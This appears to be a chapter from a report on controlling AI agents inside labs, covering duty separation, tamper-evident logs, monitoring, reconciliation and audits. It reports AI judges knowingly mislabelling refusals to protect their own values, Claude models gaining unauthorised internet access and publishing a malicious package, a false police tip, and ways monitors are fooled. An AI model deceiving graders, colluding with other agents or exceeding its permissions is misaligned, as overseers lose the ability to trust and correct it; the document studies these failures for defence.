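Some judges explained in their reasoning that training on the correct label would remove behaviour they considered right. One wrote that the truthful answer was "non-compliant", described this effect, and returned "compliant".

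The stricter definition no longer let judges count an ethical refusal as obedience to a higher instruction, as they sometimes had. But Mythos Preview mostly went from giving wrong labels to giving none. It gave no valid answer 75.6% of the time under that definition, usually because it refused to grade. When the researchers offered an explicit option to decline, the Claude judges mostly took it, and none returned the correct label. A lab should therefore report how often a judge declines as well as how often it is wrong, and send the declined cases to a person.

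Judge models from other developers gave wrong labels in 1.1% to 14.4% of standard cases. This doesn't show that they are more honest in general, because the researchers chose subjects on which Claude models tend to hold strong views. Another developer's model might behave the same way on other subjects.

The problem also appeared in a longer task, in which agents audited another model and labelled its behaviour at the end. In the standard version, Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten audits, Sonnet 4.6 in seven of ten, and GPT-5.4 in none. In the reversed version, none of the 30 audits had a wrong label. In one report, Opus 4.6 described the refusal accurately but labelled it "compliant", so a system that read only the labels would have missed the refusal.

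Not telling the judge how the lab will use the label helps, but Mythos Preview still gave wrong labels 27.8% of the time when the researchers removed the sentence about consequences. Labs can also use the experiment to test any AI grader, by running the grader twice on the same transcripts with opposite stated consequences. If the labels change, the lab should not use that grader for that task.

Lynch and colleagues point out that the two failures could combine. A research agent might sabotage a run it objected to, and a judge that shared the objection might decline to report the sabotage. This would be a deliberate form of the shared errors discussed in the previous section. They did not observe both failures in the same experiment.

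### How Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts

In 2026, Anthropic found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyber security evaluations. The models had instructions saying that they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left them connected. The company's search for such cases is the largest published example of evaluation triage, and it went wrong once before it worked:

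| Stage | Duty | Who or what performed it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First search | Triage | AI agents, over about 141,000 transcripts | Three incidents, disclosed on July 30 |
| Gathering transcripts for METR in August | Check on the first search | Anthropic | A set that the first search had missed, containing a fourth incident |
| Wider search, first stage | Triage | A scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses | 9.2 million of about 481 million transcripts flagged |
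| Wider search, second stage | Triage and provisional grading | Claude | The same four incidents, and no others as serious |
| Assessment | Grading and write-up | Anthropic's researchers, with AI graders | A revised account of the first three incidents |
| Investigation | Independent check | METR, for an initial eight weeks | Agreed, with access to staff and confidential information |

People decided how widely to search. Software then filtered out about 98% of the transcripts, and Claude examined the rest. People decided how serious the incidents were and what to disclose. Anthropic's summary gives the outcome of Claude's review, but not how many transcripts Claude referred to people or how many cleared transcripts people reread. Claude was also judging the conduct of Claude models.

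The first search seems to have failed because it never covered the missing set. Anthropic found this gap because someone outside the company needed the files. Reading a random sample of the 141,000 transcripts would not have revealed it. A lab can catch such a gap by comparing the number of transcripts searched with the number of evaluation runs in the launcher's log.

The wider search found all four known incidents again, which served as an unplanned test of how well it detects incidents. But four is a small sample, and a search that caught only 47% of incidents would still have a 5% chance of finding all four. The same outside partner had also built all the evaluations involved, so the search may be worse at finding other kinds of incidents.

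Reading transcripts at random would not have been a realistic alternative. The four incidents comprised seven evaluation runs, and people would have had to read about 45 million of the 481 million transcripts to have an even chance of finding at least one of them. For events this rare, the lab has to use machine triage and put its effort into testing it.

The assessment also shows why graders should not rely on a model's own explanation. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because Claude kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic later concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

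In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read models' written reasoning after the fact. They would have missed this incident because Mythos 5's reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing was real. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much better judges when they saw the results of its actions one at a time, without the original's reasoning or the rest of the session. They judged that 79% of the results came from real systems, while the original had clearly recognised this in only about 1% of its actions.

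Anthropic's researchers designed the AI graders for this assessment and read outputs the graders flagged, but could not check every output. They are most confident in comparisons between two conditions scored by the same grader. A grader that is equally lenient in both conditions will get both rates wrong but may still show which is higher. However, a release decision often depends on an absolute rate, such as how often a model does something dangerous, which a lenient grader will get wrong.

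### What a check of the passed transcripts can find

Suppose 50 of 10,000 evaluation transcripts show a real problem. A triage agent flags 245, including 45 of the 50. People read all 245 and find the 45. Nobody reads the other 9,755, five of which also show a problem.

The lab decides to check the agent's work by having people read 300 of the 9,755 at random. The chance that they find at least one of the five is about:

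1 − (1 − 300/9,755)⁵ ≈ 14%

The check therefore finds nothing about six times out of seven. A much worse agent could produce the same result, so finding nothing does not prove that the agent is reliable. If the agent had missed 95 problems instead of five, it would have caught only about a third of the total, and a random sample of 300 would still contain none of the 95 about one time in 20.

A larger sample soon takes a lot of time to read. The lab would need to read about 1,260 transcripts for an even chance of finding at least one of the five, and about 4,400 for a 95% chance. At ten minutes each, reading 4,400 transcripts would take more than 700 hours.

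Seeded tests measure the catch rate with far less reading. The lab could mix 50 transcripts with known problems into the pile and count how many the agent flags. If it flags 45, its catch rate on such problems is probably between 79% and 96%. Since people found 45 real problems, a catch rate of about 90% suggests that there were around 50, of which the agent missed about five. The lab can make this estimate without anyone reading the 9,755 transcripts, but it does not learn which problems the agent missed.

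The estimate holds only if the planted problems are as hard to spot as the real ones. If the agent missed those five because nobody had thought of that kind of problem, nobody will have planted it either, so reading transcripts at random is still worthwhile. A random sample of 300 would probably miss all five among the 9,755, but if an unforeseen problem affected 1% of the passed transcripts, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

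The lab can also direct some of the reading. Suppose a separate system ranks the passed transcripts by how suspicious they look, and three of the five are among the top 1,000. Reading 300 of those 1,000 would have a 66% chance of finding at least one. The ranking should not come from the triage agent, which has already judged these transcripts harmless. Whenever people do find a missed problem, they should search all the passed transcripts for others like it and add it to the seeded tests. (A later section covers sampling for audits.)

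### A workable division

The filter from earlier examples can show how the duties fit together. Suppose an agent proposes that loosening it would produce a better model:

1. **Fix the measure.** A researcher writes down the test, the number of runs, the smallest improvement that would count and how they will treat failed runs. The system stores this where the agent cannot change it.
2. **Approve the computing.** A second researcher approves that number of runs. Any further run needs another approval and appears in the final report.
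3. **Run it.** The agent starts the runs through the job launcher. The launcher sends the raw results to storage that the agent cannot write to, and gives it a copy to work with.
4. **Grade it.** Fixed code calculates the scores where possible. Where the answers need judgement, a grader with no stake in the filter sees them without knowing which version produced them and without the agent's explanation.
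5. **Decide.** The agent may propose a finding, but a named person accepts or rejects it after comparing it with the stored measure and the full list of runs.

The same division works for a safety evaluation, but the model under test must also be unable to read the answers or edit the grading code. An agent may flag a transcript, suggest how serious it is and recommend closing the case, but it should not be able to close the case itself.

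Banks already separate similar duties when they validate the statistical models that help them decide whom to lend to. American supervisors expect "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the competence and standing to change how the bank uses a model. The developers are the first line of defence, validators independent of them are the second, and internal auditors, who check the validators, are the third.

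*Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) proposes rules for using agents in this process. An agent may draft claims, requests and tests, but it may not set the severity of a finding, approve a model or close a case. If the system fails to save a decision, the case stays pending rather than counting as approved. A workflow without a language model runs alongside the agent, which gets credit for detection only for faults that the workflow's fixed tests have not already reported. A lab could use this last rule to find out whether a triage agent adds anything to a simple search.

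No bank has shown that the design works, and Ahmadi Achachlouei has not yet tested it with a real agent. An earlier version of the test passed all 62 of its own checks even though it left missing or invalid answers out of the miss rate, so an agent could have improved its score by failing to answer. An evaluation therefore needs a reviewer other than its designer, even when all its automated checks pass.

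The comparison with banking has limits. Validators can eventually check a lending model's predictions against actual defaults, but a lab hopes never to see the disasters its evaluations are meant to predict, so it has fewer outcomes against which to check its graders. The supervisory guidance for banks that took effect in April 2026, SR 26-2, also excludes generative and agentic AI from its definition of a model and leaves each bank to decide how to control them.

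A lab can let agents explore freely in a sandbox and change their measures as often as they like, provided that it treats the results as ideas to test. This preserves the exploration that researchers may worry about losing, since much good research begins with someone trying things to see what happens. The lab needs the full division of duties when someone wants to use a result to change a training run, relax a safeguard or release a model. At that point, it should repeat the experiment with a measure fixed in advance, which will usually distinguish a real effect from one that came from choosing the best of 20 runs.

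## Recording what agents do and checking it afterwards

A list of an agent's runs is good evidence only if the agent could not have removed any from the list. Anyone who can alter the record can hide a missing approval, a swapped file or an unauthorised job, so recording is a separate duty. Nick Leeson hid his trading losses at Barings for more than two years partly because he also ran the office that recorded his trades.

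The record also covers work that nobody approves in advance, which is most of what agents do. Humans can check that work only by looking at the record later.

### What an entry should hold

Take the researcher who asks an agent to loosen a training filter. The log should let a stranger reconstruct the change a year later without asking anyone involved:

| Field | What it holds for the filter change | Where it comes from |
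|---|---|---|
| Agent | The agent's account, its session and the version of the model | Identity system |
| Requester | The researcher who gave the instruction | System that received the instruction |
| Approver | The second researcher, confirmed by a security key | Approval system |
| Exact change | Hashes of the code, settings and data | Codebase and job launcher |
| Reason | The original request, the approver's own sentence, and the agent's explanation, labelled as the agent's | Approval system |
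| Time | When each step happened | The logging service's clock |

The agent supplies only its own explanation. If it filled in the other fields, it would hold two incompatible duties, executing actions and recording them. Recording the model version matters because an upgrade can change what an agent does with the same permissions, as Anthropic found with its incident-response agent.

The log should also include refused and failed attempts. Otherwise, an agent that tried five forbidden routes before finding a permitted one would look the same as an agent that went straight to the permitted one.

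Each service that carries out a step should send a record of it to a logging service, which can add entries but cannot change them. Investigators and auditors need to read everything, while researchers need the entries for their own projects. Agents should not be able to read the alerts about themselves or the rules that produce those alerts, because they could learn which actions go unnoticed.

Nobody should be able to delete a log entry before a date fixed in advance. For training code, that date should be years away, since a flaw may take months to show. However, agents sometimes print passwords or personal data, which a lab may have to remove. The lab can keep long text in a separate store and put only its hash in the log. Two people from outside the research team can then remove the text, while the log keeps the hash and a new entry recording the removal.

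### A hash chain with three entries

Append-only storage accepts new entries but refuses edits and deletions, so an agent with permission to write to the log cannot change or delete earlier entries. An administrator who can change the storage settings may still be able to. A hash chain can reveal tampering but does not prevent it.

Each entry in the chain includes the hash of the entry before it:

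hash of an entry = hash(its content + the previous entry's hash)

Suppose the second researcher approved version 7 of the filter, but the launcher ran version 8. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00, agent proposes version 7 | 0000 | a41c |
| 2 | 10:15, second researcher approves version 7 | a41c | 7be0 |
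| 3 | 10:20, launcher runs version 8 | 7be0 | 19d5 |

Someone who wants to hide the mismatch edits entry 2 so that it shows approval of version 8.

1. The new text produces a different hash, c33f, which does not match the stored 7be0.
2. The forger replaces 7be0 with c33f. Entry 3 still gives 7be0 as the previous hash, so the mismatch has only moved down a line.
3. The forger corrects entry 3 and recalculates its hash, which becomes 52b8. All three entries now fit together.
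4. At 10:30, before the forgery, the security team had copied the latest hash, 19d5, to a system that the forger cannot reach. The chain now ends in 52b8, so the team knows that someone has rewritten it.

Without the copied hash, a forger who could rewrite the whole log would leave no trace. That one short value is enough to reveal changes to any earlier entry. It also reveals the deletion of entry 3, which checking the chain alone would not, because the first two entries still form a valid chain. If the team copies the hash once an hour, a forger has up to an hour to rewrite the newest entries without being detected.

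A matching hash proves that the entries are the ones that existed when the team made its copy, in the same order. It does not prove that the entries are true or that the log is complete. If the launcher reports version 7 while running version 8, the chain preserves the false report, and an event that nobody logged leaves no gap in the chain.

Log entries can go missing without any dishonesty. In Jing's tests (September 2026), 9.66% to 31.32% of entries silently disappeared when several processes wrote to the log at once. This can happen if two services both read entry 3 as the latest, each write an entry 4, and the second overwrites the first. The surviving chain may still pass every check. If entries were lost independently at those rates, a change with four entries would have a complete record only 22% to 67% of the time.

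The usual remedy is to put all new entries in a single queue. The launcher should also wait for confirmation that its entry is safely stored before it starts a job. A broken log will then stop work and annoy researchers, so a lab might let small sandbox experiments continue and save their entries later. Training runs and permission changes should wait until the log works again.

### One switch for a filter and its log

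Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed a failure that a hash chain would not have revealed. According to The Next Web, the company uses classifiers to block answers that could help someone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

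The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". Anyone checking for alerts would have seen none from these platforms, just as if the filter had been working and nobody had asked anything dangerous.

The raw transcripts survived, so Anthropic could search them afterwards. Claude Sonnet 5 examined every message that people had sent and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

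| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | What staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | No reading reported |
| Deliberate attempts to test the safeguards | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | All 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. This is somewhat reassuring, but it depends heavily on one model's ability to recognise a dangerous conversation. The search also took place up to eleven months later, too late to withhold answers people had already received.

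A control and its log should therefore have separate settings, owned by different people. If the setting had turned off only the blocking, the log would still have filled with warnings that nobody had acted on. Turning off either setting should create an entry in another log that neither setting affects. Exemptions should also expire. With a 30-day limit, somebody would have had to renew this one about eleven times.

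The text of a dangerous conversation may itself be hazardous, which can be a good reason to keep it out of an ordinary log. The lab can restrict access to the text and still record when the filter flagged something and on which platform.

Separate systems record how many exchanges the models answered and how many the filter scanned, and comparing the two counts might have exposed the failure within a day. On these platforms the counts should have been close, but the filter had scanned none of the exchanges. Anthropic had not considered the platforms as a source of risk in its February report, so nobody would have known to compare the counts there. It concluded that the discovery of this failure made other, similar problems more likely.

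### Monitoring in place of approval

Monitoring is a compensating control for work that goes ahead without a person's approval. Software or people read the record, during the work or after it, and look for actions that somebody should have refused. Its value depends on a chain of steps:

chance of stopping a harmful action = share of activity covered × share of that examined × catch rate × share of alerts handled correctly

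Suppose monitoring covers 90% of agents' sessions, examines one in ten of those, and catches 80% of the harmful ones it examines, and staff handle 90% of the resulting alerts correctly. Then about 6.5% of harmful sessions lead to the right response. Catching every harmful session examined would raise that to 8.1%, while examining every covered session would raise it to 65%. The right response still prevents harm only if it comes in time.

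Both Anthropic and OpenAI expanded their monitoring in 2026. In February, Anthropic's listed safeguards included automatic offline monitoring of Claude Code, which reads transcripts after the work is done, and separate monitoring of pull requests. On August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged that the main gap was evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. The company had monitored some high-risk evaluations, a few in real time, but had generally only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

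OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on October 29, describes the newer of the two systems:

| Activity | Anthropic, August 31 | OpenAI, October 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in ordinary internal use | Offline monitoring of most use of frontier models; sandboxes or classifiers on the most autonomous work | Four automated layers, followed by a human response |
| Evaluations | Real-time classifier on internal cyber security evaluations | Every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra |
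| Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks for rewards | Real-time classifier in higher-risk tasks, with some still paused | Every run of those models |

A week earlier, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), a review published by METR, reported gaps in what OpenAI's monitoring covered in July.

OpenAI's four layers are activation probes, which detect warning signs in a model's internal signals, then a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. Layering lets a lab apply a light check widely and reserve more intensive ones for suspicious cases, but misses accumulate. If each layer received only what the previous one passed on, and each passed on 95% of the harmful cases, people would see about 81% of them. The first layer needs a low threshold for raising alerts, because later layers cannot recover a case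 it dismissed.

Neither company relies on monitoring alone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* combines it with sandboxes during research and with blocking safeguards.

### Who acts on an alert

If the classifier in Anthropic's real-time system detects a model aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape or unexpectedly gaining internet access, the system blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Stopping the action therefore does not depend on how quickly anyone responds. A false alarm interrupts the task, which is tolerable in an evaluation but less so halfway through a repair to a live system.

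A person has to decide how to respond to an offline alert, and Anthropic found that reviewers sometimes made the wrong decision. Its monitors check the tasks used in reinforcement learning for flaws, such as ways to earn a reward by cheating. By spring 2026, the company was producing tasks faster than it could check them, and a person had to rule on each flagged task. Reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, and the flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

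Anthropic froze changes to these tasks for about a month starting in April. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use and reinstated them only after they were fixed. It is also tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

Société Générale's control staff made a similar mistake when they cleared alerts about Kerviel. Raising and closing an alert should be separate duties, just as proposing and approving a change should be. Whoever built the task or directed the agent can explain the alert, but somebody else should close it and record the evidence for closing it. Another person can then review a sample of the dismissals. A lab that counts only open alerts would reward reviewers for dismissing them.

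Alerts also need an owner and a deadline. If nobody answers a serious alert within, say, 15 minutes, the system could suspend the agent's permissions until somebody does.

Acting on alerts during training could also teach a model to evade the monitor, much as a proposing agent can learn to satisfy its reviewer. To avoid encouraging this, Anthropic modified the version of its classifier used in reinforcement learning.

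### The false police tip

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, and one page had a form for people with information about the killing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the site gave none.

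The model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out forms. Anthropic found the model's false tip in its own test logs on September 28, 72 days after it was recorded, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Police learned of the tip only on October 7, when Anthropic told them, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable.

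The tip did little damage, partly by luck, because it went to spam and no investigator received it. If it had reached a detective, the police could have spent those weeks looking for a witness who did not exist. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which disclosed the incident on October 9, also describes other cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw or worked around a restriction. Anthropic judged that all of these incidents, including the tip, had minimal real-world impact.

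In August, Anthropic had searched recent evaluation transcripts of models it had not yet released, looking for sandbox escapes and faulty set-ups. Even if that search had worked perfectly, it would probably have missed the tip, because Haiku 4.5 was already on sale and filling in a form on a website the model was allowed to visit is not an escape.

Two other incidents at the company also went unnoticed for weeks or months:

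| Incident | Time before the company noticed | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside system in January 2026 | About seven months | Staff were gathering transcripts for METR |
| Contractors exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work | Several weeks | A tip from outside |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the false police tip | 72 days | Anthropic's test logs |

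SecurityWeek gives the date of the January incident, and The Next Web describes the contractors. Anthropic contained the contractors' access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but a lab that measured only its response time would miss the weeks before. A lab should measure the time from the action to the alert, from the alert to a person's decision, and from the decision to telling anyone affected. For the police tip, the first two stages together took 72 days, and telling the police took another nine.

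Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Other labs could also rely on preventive controls first, giving agents narrow permissions and widening them only after showing that monitoring would detect their misuse in time.

### Comparing approvals with what is running

Monitoring is designed to flag suspicious behaviour, so it can miss a change that looks ordinary. In reconciliation, someone outside the workflow compares the list of approved changes with what is actually running, much as a bookkeeper checks a ledger against a bank statement. They investigate every difference, whether or not it looks suspicious.

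The two lists have to come from different sources. The approved list comes from the approval system, and the other should come directly from the computers, through a read-only account. If the reconciler gets the second list from the launcher instead, both lists may contain the same error. Fixed code can compare the hashes, and a person who does not report to the research team should handle any differences.

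Suppose the morning comparison produces this result for a training run:

| | Approved | Running |
|---|---|---|
| Job | 611 | 611 |
| Code | 3b9e | 3b9e |
| Settings | d270 | d270 |
| Data | 52d0 | 8f17 |

The job number, code and settings match, but the data does not. The reconciler might proceed as follows:

1. **Contain it.** Pause the run and prevent anyone from using its output, but keep all the files.
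2. **Find the difference.** The two data lists are identical except that the running version includes an extra folder of 4,000 documents.
3. **Find the source.** The storage system's history shows that the agent added the folder 40 minutes after the approval.
4. **Test the explanation.** The agent's notes describe the folder as one that the approved list had left out by accident. The reconciler checks the original request, which excluded it because its documents contained answers to the lab's evaluation questions.
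5. **Decide about the run.** The approval does not cover this data. The lab discards the partly trained model and restarts from the approved list.
6. **Repair the control.** The launcher had checked the hashes of the code and settings but not of the data. The lab fixes it, then compares the data for every earlier run that the same launcher started.

The reconciler can stop the run before determining whether the agent made an honest mistake, but should not close the case on the agent's explanation alone. Keeping the case open matters most, because one mismatch may be the only visible sign of a fault that affected many runs.

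Other mismatches need different responses. A job running without approval needs to be stopped at once. An approved change that is not running may be harmless, but if it was a security fix, the lab is less protected than its records indicate. Two runs under a single approval may mean the launcher failed to mark the approval as used.

Reconciliation can also miss temporary changes. An hourly comparison of settings has about a 1 in 360 chance of detecting a ten-second lapse like the one at Bashi AI. For permissions and monitoring, the reconciler should therefore compare approvals with the full history of changes, not just the current settings.

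Comparing totals can reveal events that nobody logged. A cluster of 1,000 chips provides 24,000 chip-hours a day. If the logged jobs account for 21,600 and the meters show 2,208 idle, 192 chip-hours are missing, enough for eight chips to have run an unlogged job all day. But if the meters are accurate only to within 1%, the error could be as large as 240 chip-hours, and a job of that size could go undetected.

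## Testing whether the controls work and showing it to outsiders

A lab can log every change and reconcile every run and still have approvers who catch nothing. Auditors therefore test whether each control would work if people followed it (design effectiveness) and whether people did follow it (operating effectiveness). Citibank's control was poorly designed because staff completed all three required approvals, but the software never showed them the total they were sending. GMAC had a sound rule that signers check the facts, but the signers ignored it.

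### Testing a rule that critical code needs a human approver

Suppose a lab requires a person to approve every change to critical code. To test the design, the auditor tries to get a harmless change past the rule:

- Put critical code in a folder that the rule does not cover.
- Approve the change from an employee's account that an agent can use.
- Have the requester approve it.
- Edit the change after approval.
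- Switch the rule off, merge the change and switch the rule back on.

If any attempt to bypass the controls succeeds, the design has failed, even if nobody has ever exploited the gap. If software blocks an attempt, one test is usually enough, because a fixed rule gives the same result until somebody changes it. The auditor can check the settings history for such changes. Like a human reviewer, an AI reviewer needs repeated tests, because Jing found that models often ruled differently on the same action.

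To test whether people followed the rule, the auditor draws a random sample of merges from the codebase's history, because a sample from the approval system would leave out every merge that nobody approved.

The auditor also has to define a failure carefully. During Bashi AI's two weeks of strict enforcement, agents used the technical lead's account to approve some merges. An auditor who sampled 60 merges from that period would have found no failures by checking only for approval from a second account, but about 16 by requiring evidence that a person had made the decision.

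### What a clean sample proves

If the auditor checks n approvals and finds no failures, the highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Approvals checked, with no failures | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The 95% means that if the true rate were above 4.9%, a sample of 60 would contain no improper approvals less than one time in 20. In a lab that merges 5,000 critical changes a month, a rate of 4.9% would be about 240 improper approvals a month. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks, or 500 hours at ten minutes each.

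Software can do much of this testing without sampling. It can check every merge to confirm that a permitted account approved the final version. People can then spend their time on what software cannot settle, such as whether the approver understood the change.

One failure in 60 raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 7.7%. The auditor should find out why it happened and must not replace the failed item with another. If the cause was a setting that anyone could change, the design has failed too, and a larger sample would not help.

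A random sample of 60 merges from 5,000 has only a 1.2% chance of including a given bad merge, so a clean sample is weak evidence that no sabotage occurred. It also does not show that the approvers would have caught a flaw.

### What seeded tests prove

If a lab plants 20 defects in critical changes and its reviewers catch 14, the observed catch rate is 70%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. The lab can rule out that its reviewers approve almost everything, but it can't tell whether they miss more than half of such defects or about one in eight.

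A sample of 20 planted defects is also too small to show improvement. If reviewers caught 14 one quarter and 17 the next, a manager might credit the new training course. But even if the team's ability had not changed, its count would move up or down by at least three about a third of the time. With 200 planted defects and 140 caught, the plausible range for the catch rate narrows to about 63% to 76%.

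If a lab finds no problems in a sample of 60 approvals and catches 14 of 20 planted defects, the two results together mean it could be stopping anywhere from about 44% to 88% of similar defects. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the planted-defect test, so the lab should plant more defects before it samples more approvals.

### Duties without a named owner

Sampling and seeded tests show only how a control worked during the period the auditor examined. Carlucci and colleagues looked for ways a lab's controls could be incomplete from the start or stop working later. They modeled a generic lab from public documents, including safety frameworks, risk reports and laws, and analyzed it using three methods developed for complex, safety-critical systems.

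Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) treats the published documents as a design. For each control, the analyst writes down who acts, what they act on and how they learn the result, then marks whatever the documents leave blank. The model had 21 rows and produced about 50 points that the documents would need to settle. Four duties had no publicly named owner:

- keeping the policy on what a model may access up to date
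- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing the quarterly summaries that California requires
- pausing, restricting or rerouting a model if confidence in it drops
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

The documents also describe sandboxes, access controls, lists of permitted commands and automated tests of security-sensitive code, but do not identify who writes the policies behind them. Code reviewers judge one change at a time, so a policy could loosen through many small edits that each look reasonable.

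A senior safety officer can allow temporary internal use of an AI model before a full audit, but no named person has the matching power to withdraw it. This finding is slightly weaker than it sounds, because the organizational model also lists the same officer as able to restrict the scope of deployment. The clearer gap is that nobody is publicly responsible for withdrawing an AI model already in use when something goes wrong.

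Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that a lab may have assigned a duty internally without saying so publicly. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, looked for documented safeguards that seven AI companies used to control their own models and found none. Anthropic and OpenAI have since described several. An outsider in 2025 could not have known whether the companies lacked such safeguards or had not published them.

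### How sound controls stop working

Analysts use Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to examine how each control action could cause harm. Someone might fail to take the action, take it when they should not, take it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or too late. In one of Carlucci and colleagues' examples, staff order an agent to stop only after it has done damage. They may have recognised the danger but followed a slow procedure, or the alert may have waited in a queue. OpenAI had reported a delay of about 30 minutes before review, during which an agent that acted every ten seconds would take about 180 actions.

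It makes sense to require two people to start a risky job, but one person should be able to stop it alone.

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) looks for trouble that arises when every part is working within its normal range. It produced four patterns:

- **Controls drift together.** Exceptions accumulate, staff remove alerts that never caught anything, and review rules stay the same while the volume of code grows. The same pressures loosen every control at once.
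- **A new model arrives overnight.** Its behaviour changes immediately, but the monitors and instructions still suit the old one.
- **Agents' work becomes the standard.** Agents write code, tests and documentation, then read them as context for the next task. A bias in the model can end up in the tests that should detect it.
- **The agent's explanation steers the reviewer.** The approval step described earlier, in which the reviewer judges the code first, is meant to prevent this.

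The first pattern is easy to miss because the controls' miss rates multiply. Suppose four controls fail independently and each misses 10% of harmful changes, so one in 10,000 gets past all four. If each miss rate drifts to 20%, no single control looks disastrous, but 16 times as many harmful changes get through.

The evidence for the patterns is uneven. Anthropic's incident-response agent, which found a new way to get a fix pushed after an upgrade, is a real example of the second. The closest case to the third is Anthropic's use of Claude Opus 4.6 to repair the software that evaluated it, although nobody has shown that this biased the results. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank the patterns by likelihood or severity. They also caution that other analysts might find different hazards, and that FRAM assumes people and systems are doing their best. The method would therefore not cover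 an agent that was trying to defeat the controls.

### A schedule for checking the controls

A lab can use these patterns to decide what to check and when. No study has established the best intervals, so the ones below are starting points:

| When | What to check or do |
|---|---|
| Every week | Agents' pull requests per hour of reviewers' time; merges to critical code without a valid approval; seeded defects caught, as a running total; share of agent activity monitored; time from alert to decision; number and age of exceptions |
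| After any upgrade to the proposing or reviewing model | Repeat the attempts to get round each rule, the seeded tests and the tests of the monitors; work out again what each agent can reach through others |
| After 24 hours | End emergency exceptions |
| After 30 days | End all other exceptions unless someone who does not benefit from them renews them |
| Every three months | Have someone outside the team reread sampled approvals and confirm that each duty has a named owner |

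Exceptions should also end when the model changes, since whoever approved them was judging the old one. Until a new model passes the tests, it should have narrower permissions and a person should approve the changes it makes.

The lab should decide in advance which test results will move approvals from an automated reviewer back to a human. Suppose the reviewer normally catches 90% of seeded defects, and the lab plants 50 after an upgrade. The lab could withdraw its power to approve if the reviewer catches 40 or fewer. A reviewer still at 90% would fail this test about 2% of the time, while one that had dropped to 70% would fail 96% of the time. The test is less likely to catch smaller declines, and a reviewer at 80% would fail 56% of the time.

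Other results should have the same effect without waiting for a statistical test:

- An attempt to get round the rule succeeds.
- Someone finds a serious flaw in a change that the reviewer approved.
- The reviewer's instructions or permissions change without approval.
- The monitoring that compensates for the missing human approver stops working.

Any one member of the security team should be able to withdraw automated approval, but restoring it should take two people. This reverses the imbalance that Carlucci and colleagues found. Once automated approval is withdrawn, changes must wait for a reviewer with enough time to read them.

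### Who can check from outside the team

A team that tests its own controls has an interest in the result. Several other groups could check, but they see very different things:

| Who checks | What they can see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Potentially all logs, settings and staff, and it can plant its own tests | It works for the company |
| Board | Reports from management and auditors, and anything else it demands | It may see only summaries |
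| METR, by agreement | The company's report and the confidential material the company shares | It has no power to compel access |
| Regulator | What the law requires the company to send | It may receive conclusions without the underlying records |

Internal auditors can test more than anyone else, provided they report to the board and not to the head of research. They also need to return and confirm that managers fixed the problems the audit found, a step Barings missed.

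Stix and colleagues recommend two dedicated bodies for AI used inside a lab: a board that supervises deployment decisions and a team that enforces the rules through monitoring and human review. Separating them would help only if the board could get evidence without going through the team it supervises.

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows that an invited outsider can find flaws in a lab's evidence even when it agrees with the lab's conclusion. METR examined the section on whether Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable model could cause a catastrophe by automating research. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It judged the report's own evidence inadequate, criticised the small staff survey, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

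That is a useful check on reasoning, and Anthropic did not prevent METR from publishing an unfavourable assessment. But the section was about what the model could do, not whether people approved its code properly. Rein and Kaufman's review of OpenAI came closer to an operational test, because they had deep access and tried to get past the monitoring. A similar review of approvals would let the outside reviewer choose the sample of merges and plant the defects.

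### What California and the EU require

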